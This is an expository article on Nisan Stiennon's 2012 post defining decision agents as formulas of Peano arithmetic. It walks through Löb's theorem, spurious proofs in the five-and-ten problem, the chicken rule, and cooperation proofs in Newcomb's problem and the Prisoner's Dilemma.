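# Nisan Stiennon's "Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents" and agents that act on proofs

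## The problem the post took up: choosing an action by proving what follows from it

Nisan Stiennon published *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* on 3 February 2012 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and decision theory. The post defines a decision-making agent as a formula of Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. The agent has two possible actions, and which one it takes depends on what Peano arithmetic can prove about its own choice and the payoffs. Stiennon wrote the post while working through Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), to set out some of its ideas with all the proofs. Stiennon credits those ideas to Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, claims no originality, and warns that the post may contain misreadings of Slepnev and new errors.

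Both posts concern agents that are part of the world they act on. Ordinary decision theory treats the outcome as a function of the action, so an agent can compare the outcomes of its possible actions and pick the best. This works if the agent is outside the world it acts on. But suppose the agent is a deterministic program inside a larger deterministic program, the world, and has the source code of both. It will only ever take one action. The premise that it takes a different action is therefore false, and in classical logic a false premise implies anything, including, in Slepnev's example, that a different choice would have made Santa appear.

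Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has the agent ask, for each possible output of its decision procedure, what would follow if the procedure gave that output everywhere it runs. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe UDT as doing whatever would have seemed wisest to one's earlier self. Neither description defines what "would follow" means when the agent is deterministic. Slepnev and Nesov used proofs to define it. Their agent looks for theorems of the form "if A = x then U = u", where A is its action and U is the payoff. It finds one for each action x and takes the action with the highest u.

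### The logic behind the agents

Peano arithmetic, or PA, has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus an axiom of induction for every formula of its language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. PA is only about numbers, but every formula and every proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can give each string a code number, its Gödel number, and turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Logicians use this coding to write the formula Prv(X), which holds when some number codes a PA proof of the sentence X. They can also write PA's consistency as a sentence of arithmetic, Con(PA), which is "not Prv(0 ≠ 0)".

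An agent that reasons about itself needs a definition that mentions itself, and the diagonal lemma supplies one. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if F holds of D's Gödel number". The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* works by substitution. Let B(x) be the formula "F holds of the Gödel number of the result of substituting the numeral for x into the formula with Gödel number x", and let k be the Gödel number of B(x). Then B(k) means that F holds of the Gödel number of the result of substituting the numeral for k into B(x). That result is B(k), so B(k) is the sentence D.

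Löb's theorem does most of the damage in what follows. If PA proves "Prv(X) → X", then PA proves X. This is surprising, because everything PA proves is true, and one might expect PA to prove "Prv(X) → X" for every X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb showed in the 1950s that it does so only in the trivial case where it already proves X. His proof rests on three facts about Prv. Whenever PA proves X, it also proves Prv(X). PA proves that Prv(X → Y) and Prv(X) together give Prv(Y). And PA proves Prv(X) → Prv(Prv(X)). The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the argument to Curry's paradox, which "proves" that Santa Claus exists from the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Löb's version has "provable" in place of "true":

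1. Assume that PA proves Prv(X) → X. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (Prv(L) → X).
2. By the first two facts, PA proves that Prv(L) and Prv(Prv(L)) together imply Prv(X).
3. By the third fact, Prv(L) already implies Prv(Prv(L)). So PA proves Prv(L) → Prv(X), and with the assumption, Prv(L) → X.
4. But L is equivalent to exactly that. So PA proves L, therefore Prv(L), therefore X.

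Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let X be "0 ≠ 0". Then "Prv(X) → X" is equivalent to Con(PA), so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 ≠ 0. A consistent PA therefore does not prove Con(PA).

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent", but the new theory is unsound because that axiom is false.

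Slepnev's later slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, describe a very small agent made from these parts. The agent is offered chocolate, which it gets if and only if it answers yes. Let A be the sentence "the agent answers yes" and U "the agent gets chocolate", with U ↔ A and A ↔ Prv(A → U). Such sentences exist by the diagonal lemma. PA proves A → U from the first equivalence, so A is true and the agent gets its chocolate. Now reverse the offer, so that only "no" earns chocolate and U ↔ ¬A. Then A → U is equivalent to ¬A. If PA proved ¬A, A would be true by definition, and PA would prove A as well, making PA inconsistent. So there is no such proof, and the agent answers no by default and again gets the chocolate.

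### A search that can go wrong

Slepnev's first agent of this kind, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), is a program that could run on an ordinary computer. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = a then world() = u", then returns the action with the largest u it found.

Slepnev tried it on Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor has put $1,000 in one box, and has put $1,000,000 in a second box only if it foresaw that the agent would take the second box alone. The agent may take just the second box (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). In the world program, the predictor is another call to the agent, so the agent can easily prove from the program's text that if it takes action 1 the payoff is $1,000,000, and if it takes action 2 the payoff is $1,000. It therefore returns 1.

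This works, which is surprising because the theorem about action 2 has a false premise, and the agent could in principle find other theorems with the same premise. Suppose it also proved that action 2 pays a different amount. The two theorems together refute "agent() = 2", and from that refutation the agent can prove that action 2 pays any sum, even a billion. It would then return 2, so the refutation would be a false theorem of arithmetic. This argument requires a limit generous enough for the search to reach the natural theorem and then the one with the absurdly high payoff. Slepnev later objected that the limit is a magic constant that nobody can read off from the world program, and without any limit the agent has to stop at some theorem, which may be the wrong one.

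The five-and-ten problem shows how bad this can get. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money counts. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten UDT: valid proofs of "if I do X, the payoff is Y" that go through only because the agent does not do X. As a worked illustration, close to the example in *Embedded Agency*, take an agent with a two-line definition:

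- Take C if PA proves that C pays more than D.
- Otherwise take D.

The first line applies when there are numbers a > b such that PA proves "(A = C → U = a) and (A = D → U = b)". Suppose C gives U = 5 and D gives U = 10. One would expect PA to have no such proof, and the agent to use the second line and get 10. Now let S be the sentence "(A = C → U = 5) and (A = D → U = 0)".

1. Suppose PA proves S. Since 5 is more than 0, the first line applies and A = C.
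2. If A = C, the world pays 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half has the false premise A = D, so it is true as well. Hence S is true.
3. These two steps use only the definitions of A and U, and PA can carry them out. So PA proves Prv(S) → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
5. The first line therefore applies, and the agent takes the 5.

S is true, and PA also proves the natural theorem "A = D → U = 10". Together they show only that A is not D. The error is in using true conditionals to choose an action, because the agent makes the bad conditional true by acting on it. A comment under the 2010 post makes the same point with probabilities. In a world where action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5, an adviser can tell the agent that action 1 yields 1 and action 2 yields 5, and the agent's obedience makes both statements true.

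The example may seem rigged, since the agent chooses C if it finds a proof and D only by default. Demski and Garrabrant concede this about their own version, and consider an agent that finds a theorem for each action and takes the better one. Its choice depends on the order of the search. If it searches short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the natural theorems have very short proofs. But Slepnev points out that this result is fragile. Adding a long, pointless computation to the branch of the world program that pays 10 lengthens the natural proof, but the spurious proof doesn't use that branch and stays about as long as before. If the computation is in the branch that pays 0 instead, the agent may even choose correctly for a spurious reason.

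Adding uncertainty does not solve the problem either. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the 95 per cent case. And if the agent could take the other action only when a cosmic ray hit its circuits, it will judge that action by what an agent with damaged circuits would do next. People can have similarly odd expectations. Discussing *Decision Theory* (2018) with a reader who could not see the difficulty, Demski imagined someone who is certain of taking the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. That person still ends up with the $10, but the formal agent can hold an equally absurd belief about taking the $10, and nothing in its reasoning will then correct it.

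### Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle

On 18 December 2011 Slepnev posted an agent with no limit on proof length. The world program U and the agent A inside it can both consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever halt. The agent uses the oracle only to learn what some formal system T, such as PA, can prove, by asking whether a program that searches all of T's proofs for a given statement would ever halt. It then proceeds in three steps.

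1. If T proves A ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that T proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no such u, "break down and cry".
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. If the agent finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action.

In Newcomb's problem this agent takes only one box, which Slepnev shows with two lemmas. The first is that T proves "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 → U = 1,000". Both can be proved from the text of U without looking inside A. Slepnev thinks the only assumption T needs about the oracle is that it gives the same answer to the same question, so that the predictor's call to A and the agent's own call agree.

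The second lemma is that T proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose T proved "A = 1 → U = 42". By the first lemma, it would then also prove A ≠ 1. Step 1 would return 1, making A ≠ 1 false, but a sound T cannot prove a false statement. So step 2 finds only the two natural payoffs, and step 3 picks the action with the million payoff.

Slepnev first wrote that the spurious proof would make T inconsistent, but changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. For T to be inconsistent, it would also have to prove A = 1. If step 1 checks action 2 before action 1, T would then have to prove that the check on action 2 found no proof, and so that there is a statement T does not prove. This would amount to T proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

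The difference can cost the agent the million. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and let step 1 check action 1 first. This T proves that PA proves everything, and therefore that T does too, including A ≠ 1. So T proves that step 1 returns 1, and therefore proves A ≠ 2. But T is consistent, so it does not actually prove A ≠ 1. Step 1 finds no proof of A ≠ 1 but does find the proof of A ≠ 2, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000. For a similar reason, T cannot prove the second lemma about itself. The lemma is proved outside T, either in a stronger theory such as standard set theory or by assuming that T is sound.

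In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule blocks the first step of the derivation. A proof of S, combined with the natural theorem that D pays 10, would give a proof of A ≠ D. That proof would trigger the rule before the agent compared any payoffs, so PA can no longer conclude that a proof of S leads to A = C, and Löb's theorem can't be applied. If T is sound, the agent takes the 10.

One reader remarked that a program that always returns 1 would do just as well in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that the three steps work unchanged for many different worlds. It is easy, however, to write a world in which the agent fails at step 2. Slepnev hoped that the worlds where it does not fail are roughly the "fair" problems, where the payoff depends only on what the agent does and not on how it is built, but had no strong argument for this. The construction does define the best action as the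 one that T proves to be best, if there is one, and the 2010 agent had no definition this clean.

Nesov came up with the chicken rule. In a comment under Slepnev's post, he dates it to the previous April, when he phrased it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He and others were then discussing programs without oracles on a private mailing list about decision theory. A few days before the December post, Slepnev raised a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov saw that the rule gave a much neater result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

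The rule looks perverse, and a commenter on *Decision Theory* asked why an agent should not simply inspect its own algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and take it. Nesov asked in reply what happens if the inspection shows it taking the $5. The agent cannot tell in advance whether its situation really occurs or is one that its own decision will make impossible. By doing the opposite of what it has read, it rules out the situation in which it reads that it takes the $5. In the same discussion, Garrabrant cautioned that the rule was developed for a setting where every consequence of a theorem is also a theorem. A weaker prover might miss "I take 5" but find "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and so complete the Löbian loop.

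Using a halting oracle let Slepnev remove the arbitrary limit, but the agent could not actually run, because no computer can contain such an oracle. Stiennon replaced the program with a formula of arithmetic. A formula can contain Prv whether or not anything could compute its value, and the diagonal lemma lets it refer to itself, so it can apply the chicken rule and then compare payoffs. Such agents are in general uncomputable, and they do not reason under uncertainty. Slepnev's slides describe programs that search for proofs as the earlier version, and treat them as equivalent to the formulas when they have a provability oracle.

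## The agent written as a formula, and how it handles a simple choice

Stiennon's construction has two parts, a world function U and an agent function A. U takes no input and returns a pair of payoffs, one for player 0 and one for player 1. A takes the Gödel number of a world function and a player index i, which specifies which player the agent is, and returns one of two symbols, C or D. These stand for "cooperate" and "defect", but in a one-player problem they are just labels. Because the world is an input, the same formula A can be used for every world.

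In what follows, "A = C" is short for "A has the value C on the Gödel number of U and the index i", and "payoff" means player i's entry in the pair. The value of A comes from the first of these four lines that applies:

1. D, if PA proves A = C.
2. C, if PA proves A = D.
3. C, if there are numbers a > b such that PA proves "(A = C → payoff = a) and (A = D → payoff = b)".
4. D otherwise.

Lines 1 and 2 are the chicken rule. Line 3 compares payoffs, and line 4 is a default. The lines cover every case without overlapping, so PA can prove that A is either C or D, but not both.

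The default makes the agent asymmetric. It takes D if D is provably better, if the two actions have the same payoff, or if PA cannot prove what their payoffs are. Slepnev guessed in a comment that this was an accident. Stiennon answered that Slepnev's own agent is more symmetric because it has a third option, breaking down, which one could count as an action. Another commenter, AlexMennen, thought line 3 was too demanding because it needs an exact payoff for each action. He suggested that the agent should take C whenever PA proves, for some number a, that C's payoff is at least a and D's is at most a.

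### Turning the definition into a formula

The definition is circular because A appears in the first three of its lines. Stiennon removes the circle with a helper function H, which has one extra input, the Gödel number of an arbitrary formula X. H has the same four lines, except that they depend on what PA can prove about X instead of A. H doesn't refer to itself, so one can write it as an ordinary formula. The diagonal lemma then gives a formula A such that PA proves that A always has the same value as H when X is A. Because A has inputs, this requires a slightly more general lemma than the one for sentences. Arbital's *Diagonal lemma* notes that the lemma extends to several formulas and variables.

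The world function U needs the same treatment, because its payoffs depend on what A does when given U's Gödel number, so U has to refer to its own Gödel number. Slepnev's test for whether such a definition is legitimate, given in his slides, is that every self-reference must be inside a quotation, as a Gödel number. "A = D if and only if PA proves A = C" passes this test, but "A = D if and only if A = C" fails, and no function with the values C and D satisfies the second definition.

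A commenter called 911truther objected that line 3 fails for a different reason. The diagonal lemma applies only to formulas of arithmetic, so "PA proves" has to be shorthand for the formula Prv, which applies to the Gödel number of a fixed string of symbols. In "there are a and b such that Prv(… payoff = a …)", the a inside Prv is only a letter in that string, so the quantifier outside does not bind it. Nesov called this "a minor technical inaccuracy" and said it was unfair to open the comment with "Your work is wrong".

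Stiennon agreed that the line was shorthand and wrote it out in full, which corrected the notation without changing the agent. Let Sub be the function that takes the Gödel number of a formula and two numbers a and b, and returns the Gödel number of the formula with numerals for a and b in place of its first two free variables. A numeral is a name for a number, such as 1 + 1 + 1 for three. Line 3 then reads "there are a > b such that Prv holds of Sub(the quoted formula, a, b)". Here a and b are outside the quotation, so a quantifier can bind them. PA has to prove the statement for two particular numbers, and a proof that some such numbers exist is not enough.

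A second gap of this kind was that the variables of PA range over natural numbers, while the post treats payoffs as rational numbers, some of them negative. In a later comment, Stiennon codes a rational number as three natural numbers x, x′ and x″, standing for (x − x′)/(x″ + 1). Two such fractions are equal when their cross-products are equal, which can be stated using only natural numbers.

### Why the agent never plays chicken

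Stiennon's Lemma 1 gives the conditions PA would have to meet for either chicken line to apply. It uses the theory PA + Con(PA), which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. This theory is inconsistent exactly when PA proves "PA is inconsistent". The lemma's four parts hold for every world and either index.

1. **If PA proves A = C, then PA is inconsistent.** Suppose PA proves A = C. Then PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that line 1 applies and that A = D. PA has now proved both A = C and A = D.
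2. **If PA is inconsistent, then A = D.** An inconsistent theory proves everything, including A = C. Line 1 comes first, so it applies.
3. **If PA proves A = D, then PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent.** Suppose PA proves A = D. Then PA proves that line 2 applies unless line 1 does. Line 2 would give A = C, contradicting A = D, so PA proves that line 1 applies, in other words that PA proves A = C. PA can also prove part 1 of this lemma. Hence PA proves that PA is inconsistent.
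4. **If PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not, then A = C.** In this case PA proves its own inconsistency, so by part 2 it proves A = D. Since it is consistent, it does not prove A = C as well. Line 1 does not apply, and line 2 does.

Part 3 reaches a weaker conclusion than part 1 because of the order of the lines. Line 1 comes first, so if PA proves A = C, it can also prove what the agent does. To prove that line 2 applies, PA would first have to prove that line 1 does not, which means proving that there is no proof of A = C. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which PA cannot do. PA can only prove that either A = C or PA is inconsistent. If it has already proved A = D, it can conclude that PA is inconsistent.

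Commenters had already argued over this point under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. One had proved a version of part 1 in seven steps for the first action that the agent checks, and claimed that the proof carries over to later actions and that if one agent plays chicken, all of them do. A reader who tried the second action could prove only that S + Con(S) is inconsistent, where S is the agent's theory, but thought that the conclusion about all agents still followed. The reply was that the reader had found "a real hole" and that the conclusion looked wrong too. The reader then made a narrower claim, that if one agent plays chicken on the second action, all of them do, and when asked for a proof gave what is now part 4. The proof assumes that there are only two actions, and the reader admitted to not knowing how to handle more, but Stiennon's agent has only two.

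So to keep both chicken lines from applying, we have to assume that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. This is a stronger assumption than the consistency of PA, but anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true should accept it, because Con(PA) is then true as well, and true axioms cannot lead to a contradiction. Then, by parts 1 and 3, PA proves neither A = C nor A = D, so the agent never plays chicken. As Slepnev had put it, "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach".

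### Five or ten

Suppose U assigns player 0 the value a if A = C and b if A = D. By Proposition 2 in Stiennon's post, if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, then the agent takes C exactly when a > b.

The chicken lines do not apply, so the agent takes C if and only if line 3 applies. PA proves "(A = C → payoff = a) and (A = D → payoff = b)" directly from the definition of U. If a > b, this proof is enough for line 3 to apply, so the agent takes C.

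Suppose instead that a is at most b. Line 3 could then apply only if PA also proved a wrong payoff for one of the actions. If PA proved "A = C → payoff = a′" for some a′ other than a, then together with the correct theorem this would give a proof of A ≠ C, and hence of A = D. Part 3 of the lemma rules out such a proof. A wrong payoff for D would likewise give a proof of A = C, which part 1 rules out. So PA proves no payoffs except a and b, line 3 does not apply, and the agent takes D by default.

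The agent takes D when a = 5 and b = 10, and C when the payoffs are swapped, so it gets 10 in both cases.

The Löbian argument for taking the 5 needed PA to prove Prv(S) → S, where S is the sentence "(A = C → payoff = 5) and (A = D → payoff = 0)". For Stiennon's agent, PA proves Prv(S) → ¬S instead. A proof of S would give a proof of A = C, so line 1 would apply. The agent would then take D and get 10, which would make the second half of S false.

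Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, wrote out the bad argument line by line and marked the steps that can fail, which are those that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof". For a program that searches one proof after another, those steps require knowing a good deal about the search order. Stiennon's formula has no search order, and line 3 applies if a suitable proof exists, so the marked steps always succeed. Without line 1, the agent would therefore certainly take the 5.

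Benson-Tilsen also studied an agent with no chicken rule and a simple, known search order. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action has each one, and keeps the first payoff that PA proves. It then takes the action with the highest kept payoff. The payoff it keeps for an action is always either the true one or the first on that action's list, because if PA proves any wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent does not take the action, and from that it proves every payoff on the list, including the first.

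In the five-and-ten problem, if the list for the 5 starts with 5 and the list for the 10 starts with 0, the agent takes the 5, by Benson-Tilsen's theorem. If both lists start with the highest possible payoff, it takes the 10. In that case, a proof that the agent avoids some action would give that action the top score, and the agent would take it, so no such proof exists if PA is sound. Starting both lists at the highest payoff is therefore another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen proves that no other starting points guarantee the best payoff in every such problem.

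Line 3 of Stiennon's agent already has this feature for C. If PA proved A ≠ C, it would also prove that C pays a million, and line 3 would select C. Line 2 is therefore redundant in a simple choice, and of the two, only line 1 is needed. Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge" and it is unclear whether an agent able to edit its own source code would keep the rule.

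### Defined, but not computable

The post originally described the helper function, mistakenly, as recursive, meaning that some program computes its value for every input and always halts. A commenter called gRR proposed a world function that takes the agent's Gödel number as an input and works out what that agent does. Stiennon objected that no recursive function can do this for every agent. gRR replied that a universal Turing machine can, as long as every agent halts, and that a recursive agent does halt. Stiennon then saw that the agent was not recursive, since its value depends on whether certain statements are theorems of PA, and corrected the post to say "representable". A later edit to the comment replaced that word with "definable".

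The three words differ in what they require:

- A function is recursive if a program computes it.
- It is representable in PA if there is a formula with which PA can prove the correct value for every input.
- It is definable if there is a formula that is true of the correct value and false of all others, whether or not PA can prove it.

If PA is consistent, the representable functions are exactly the recursive ones, so the second correction follows from the first. The proofs still hold with both corrections, because the diagonal lemma requires a formula and a definable function has one.

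Stiennon argues that A is not recursive because PA would then prove which action A takes. PA can prove the result of any finite computation, but by Lemma 1 it doesn't prove which action A takes. This explains why the formula is not the record of a computation, but it doesn't quite show that no program gives the same answers. In the five-and-ten problem, for instance, a program that just prints "D" is right, though no program gives the right answer for every world.

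For example, each computer program p defines a world in which D has utility 0, and C has utility 1 if p eventually halts and −1 if it runs forever. We assume that PA is sound.

- If p halts, PA can prove it by tracing the run. So PA proves that C pays 1 and D pays 0, and the agent takes C.
- If p runs forever, suppose the agent took C anyway. Line 3 must have applied, so PA proves some payoff a for C and a lower payoff b for D. What PA proves about C is true, so a is −1 and b is lower still. But PA also proves that D pays 0. It would follow that PA proves A = C, which is impossible. The agent takes D.

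The agent therefore takes C exactly when p halts. A program that computed A for every world would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. A program with a halting oracle can compute A with three queries, one for each of the first three lines.

A person can often work out what the agent does in a particular world by assuming slightly more than PA, as Proposition 2 does. If C yields 10 and D yields 5, PA proves the equivalence "the agent takes C if and only if PA is consistent", so adding Con(PA) as an axiom is enough to prove that the agent takes the 10. If D yields the 10, Con(PA) is too weak, because it doesn't rule out the case in part 4 of the lemma, where the agent plays chicken and takes C. Adding the consistency of PA + Con(PA) rules out that case.

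## Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, between copies and between different agents

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose C or D. Each does better with D whatever the other does, but both prefer the outcome where both choose C to the one where both choose D. Proposition 3 in Stiennon's post uses these payoffs, with player 0's payoff first:

| | Player 1 chooses C | Player 1 chooses D |
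|---|---|---|
| **Player 0 chooses C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 0 chooses D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both players are the agent function A applied to the same world function, one with index 0 and the other with index 1. According to the proposition, both copies choose C if PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the same assumption that kept the agent from playing chicken in the five-and-ten problem.

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, it is nearly obvious that the two copies of an agent act alike, because both players are calls to one program with no input. Slepnev remarks there that the proof for Newcomb's problem transfers easily to the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. But Stiennon's copies have different inputs, so "copy 0 chooses C" and "copy 1 chooses C" are different sentences of arithmetic, and it takes a proof to show that they agree. Once PA proves this, line 3 of the agent's definition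 applies to both copies, because C yields 1 and D yields 0 if they act alike.

### Two proofs that the copies cooperate

The proof in the post uses Löb's theorem. Let E be the sentence "both copies choose the same action".

1. Suppose PA proves E. Then for each copy, PA proves that C pays 1 and D pays 0. Line 3 makes both copies choose C, unless a chicken line applies first.
2. If a chicken line does apply, the copies still act alike. By Lemma 1, both choose D if PA is inconsistent, and both choose C if PA is consistent but PA + Con(PA) is not.
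3. PA can carry out both of these steps, so it proves Prv(E) → E. By Löb's theorem, it proves E.
4. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, no chicken line applies. Line 3 does, and both copies choose C.

The same kind of argument made an agent without the chicken rule take the $5. Here the argument helps the agent, because Löb's theorem makes a useful sentence provable.

Slepnev commented that a properly defined agent should not need Löb's theorem here. Stiennon thought a proof without it was possible even with the existing definition, and later posted one in the comments. He again assumes that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. He starts with a copy that chooses C, then deduces what PA must have proved.

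1. Suppose copy 0 chooses C. Only line 3 can be responsible, so there are numbers a > b such that PA proves that C pays copy 0 a and D pays it b.
2. PA also proves, from the definition of the world, that C pays 1 or −1 and D pays 2 or 0. If a were any other number, PA could prove that copy 0 does not choose C. If b were any other number, PA could prove that copy 0 does not choose D. Lemma 1 rules out both proofs.
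3. Of the remaining combinations, only a = 1 and b = 0 has a > b.
4. Copy 0 gets 1 from C only if copy 1 also chooses C, and gets 0 from D only if copy 1 also chooses D. So PA has proved that the copies act alike.
5. PA can therefore prove that C pays copy 1 1 and D pays it 0. Line 3 applies to copy 1, which also chooses C.

The same argument works with the copies exchanged, so if either one chooses C, both do. PA cannot prove the assumption behind this argument, but it can consider two cases. If PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, a chicken line applies and the copies act alike, as in the first proof. Otherwise the five steps show that they act alike. PA therefore proves E, and line 3 makes both copies choose C.

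PA proves that the agents make the same choice, which is enough for the comparison in line 3. By Lemma 1, it cannot prove that they choose C.

### Why the second proof needs the converse Barcan formula

Step 2 requires PA to prove a general statement: for every number a, if a is not 1, then PA proves the sentence "a is not 1" with the numeral for a in place of the variable. PA can easily prove particular cases, such as that 7 is not 1, but this is not enough, because PA has to carry out the whole argument itself with a as a variable.

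One can't take such statements for granted, because "if X, then PA proves X" fails when X is Con(PA), assuming PA is consistent.

Stiennon gets the statements he needs from the converse Barcan formula:

Prv(for all x, F(x)) → for all x, Prv(F(x)), with the numeral for x in the second Prv.

In words, if PA proves that every number has a property, then for each number, PA proves that this number has it. The second proof is the general proof plus a line that applies it to the number in question. The reverse implication, the Barcan formula, fails if PA is consistent. For each number, PA can prove that it does not code a proof of 0 ≠ 0, but PA can't prove that no number does, because that would be a proof of its own consistency. Stiennon uses the converse Barcan formula without proving it, since a proof would be tedious and depend on exactly how one defines Prv.

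The formula leads to step 2 through a series of small results. PA proves that every number equals itself, so for each x it proves "x = x" with the numeral filled in. Hence if x = y, PA proves that x = y. Similar arguments cover sums and products, and products are needed because Stiennon's coding compares fractional payoffs by their cross-products. If x > y, then x = y + z + 1 for some z. PA proves this equation about the numerals, so it proves that x > y. If x and y differ, one of them is larger, so PA proves that they differ.

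The proof with Löb's theorem avoids all this work, because the only payoffs it needs PA to compare are 1 and 0.

### Swapping the labels

Proposition 4 swaps C and D in the payoffs, so both players get 1 if both choose D and 0 if both choose C. If only one player chooses C, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. The copies should both choose D. Stiennon could not prove this at first, so the post originally gave it as a conjecture.

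A commenter, Zetetic, was surprised and suggested swapping the letters in the proof of Proposition 3. AlexMennen replied that the agent treats C and D differently, so swapping their roles in the world without also swapping them in the agent need not swap the result. Stiennon identified where the swapped proof fails. Although a proof that C yields more is enough to make the agent choose C, a proof that C yields less is not enough to make it choose D, because it chooses D only if there is no proof that C yields more.

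Zetetic then proposed adding a line to make the agent choose D if D is provably better. Stiennon pointed out that line 3 would still come first, so one would have to show either that line 3 does not apply or that the two lines cannot both apply. Zetetic sketched an argument that they cannot both apply, since each action would then have a higher payoff than the other. Stiennon thought this was about right, but said it still required showing that PA proves a > b whenever a > b. This is one of the results that later came from the converse Barcan formula.

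A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) makes AlexMennen's point precise. It concerns programs that search for proofs about each other in a proof system whose axioms treat C and D symmetrically. For these programs, exchanging C and D everywhere in the code of both also exchanges their actions. Proposition 4 exchanges the letters only in the world function, so this kind of argument doesn't apply.

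Stiennon's eventual proof leaves the agent unchanged. Suppose copy 0 chooses C. Line 3 must have applied, and since C now pays 0 or 2 and D pays −1 or 1, PA could have proved one of three comparisons:

- **C pays 0 and D pays −1.** Both payoffs require copy 1 to choose C, so PA would have proved that copy 1 chooses C.
- **C pays 2 and D pays 1.** Both payoffs require copy 1 to choose D, so PA would have proved that copy 1 chooses D.
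- **C pays 2 and D pays −1.** PA would have proved that the copies act differently.

Lemma 1 rules out any proof of what copy 1 does, so PA must have proved that the copies act differently. Then PA also proves that copy 1 gets 2 by choosing C and −1 by choosing D, so copy 1 chooses C too. So once again, if either copy chooses C, both do. PA proves by the same two cases as before that the copies act alike, and therefore that choosing C yields 0 and choosing D yields 1.

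Unlike the proof of Proposition 3, this one must also show that the agent reaches line 4, which it does only if PA proves no comparison in favour of C. By Lemma 1, PA cannot prove a second payoff for either action, as in the five-and-ten problem. So line 3 does not apply, and both copies choose D by default.

### When the players differ

These proofs use only the order of the payoffs. The copies would still cooperate if player 1's payoffs were ten times as large as player 0's. But both players have to be A and rank the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

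In a comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev thought that different algorithms would be moderately difficult to handle, because the known solutions worked only by favouring one outcome from the start. For players with different payoffs, he wrote, "we have no foothold at all". Stiennon's proofs make progress when the payoffs differ only in scale, but not when the players disagree about which outcome to aim for.

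There has been more progress on cooperation between agents with different algorithms. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues describe work that began at a workshop in April 2013, and they thank Stiennon among others for comments. Their agents are also formulas of arithmetic, but they take the opponent's Gödel number as input instead of a world function, and they contain no payoffs or chicken rule. Game theorists already knew of the program the paper calls CliqueBot, which cooperates only with opponents whose code is identical to its own. CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, but two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other.

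FairBot's choice depends on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It is less clear what two FairBots do, since each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does. Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. The proof by Barasz and colleagues also works for two FairBots with different code.

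1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves Prv(P) → Q and Prv(Q) → P.
2. A proof of "P and Q" gives a proof of P and a proof of Q. So PA proves Prv(P and Q) → (P and Q).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q", and both FairBots cooperate.

The FairBots don't need the same proof system to cooperate. One can search for proofs in PA plus Con(PA) and the other in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because the argument uses only theorems of PA, which both systems prove.

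FairBot favours one outcome from the start, as Slepnev had said of the known solutions. Its mirror image defects if PA proves that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same three steps, with C and D exchanged, show that two of these mirror-image agents defect against each other, even though they may look more generous than FairBot.

Stiennon's agent does not cooperate with FairBot. Suppose player 0 is A and player 1 is FairBot, with the payoffs of Proposition 3. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves A = C, which Lemma 1 rules out, so FairBot defects. A defects too:

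- PA proves that C pays −1. If A = C, then line 1 did not apply, so there is no proof of A = C and FairBot defects.
- For line 3 to apply, PA would have to prove that D pays less than −1. But D pays 0 or 2, so this would refute A = D, and Lemma 1 rules that out.

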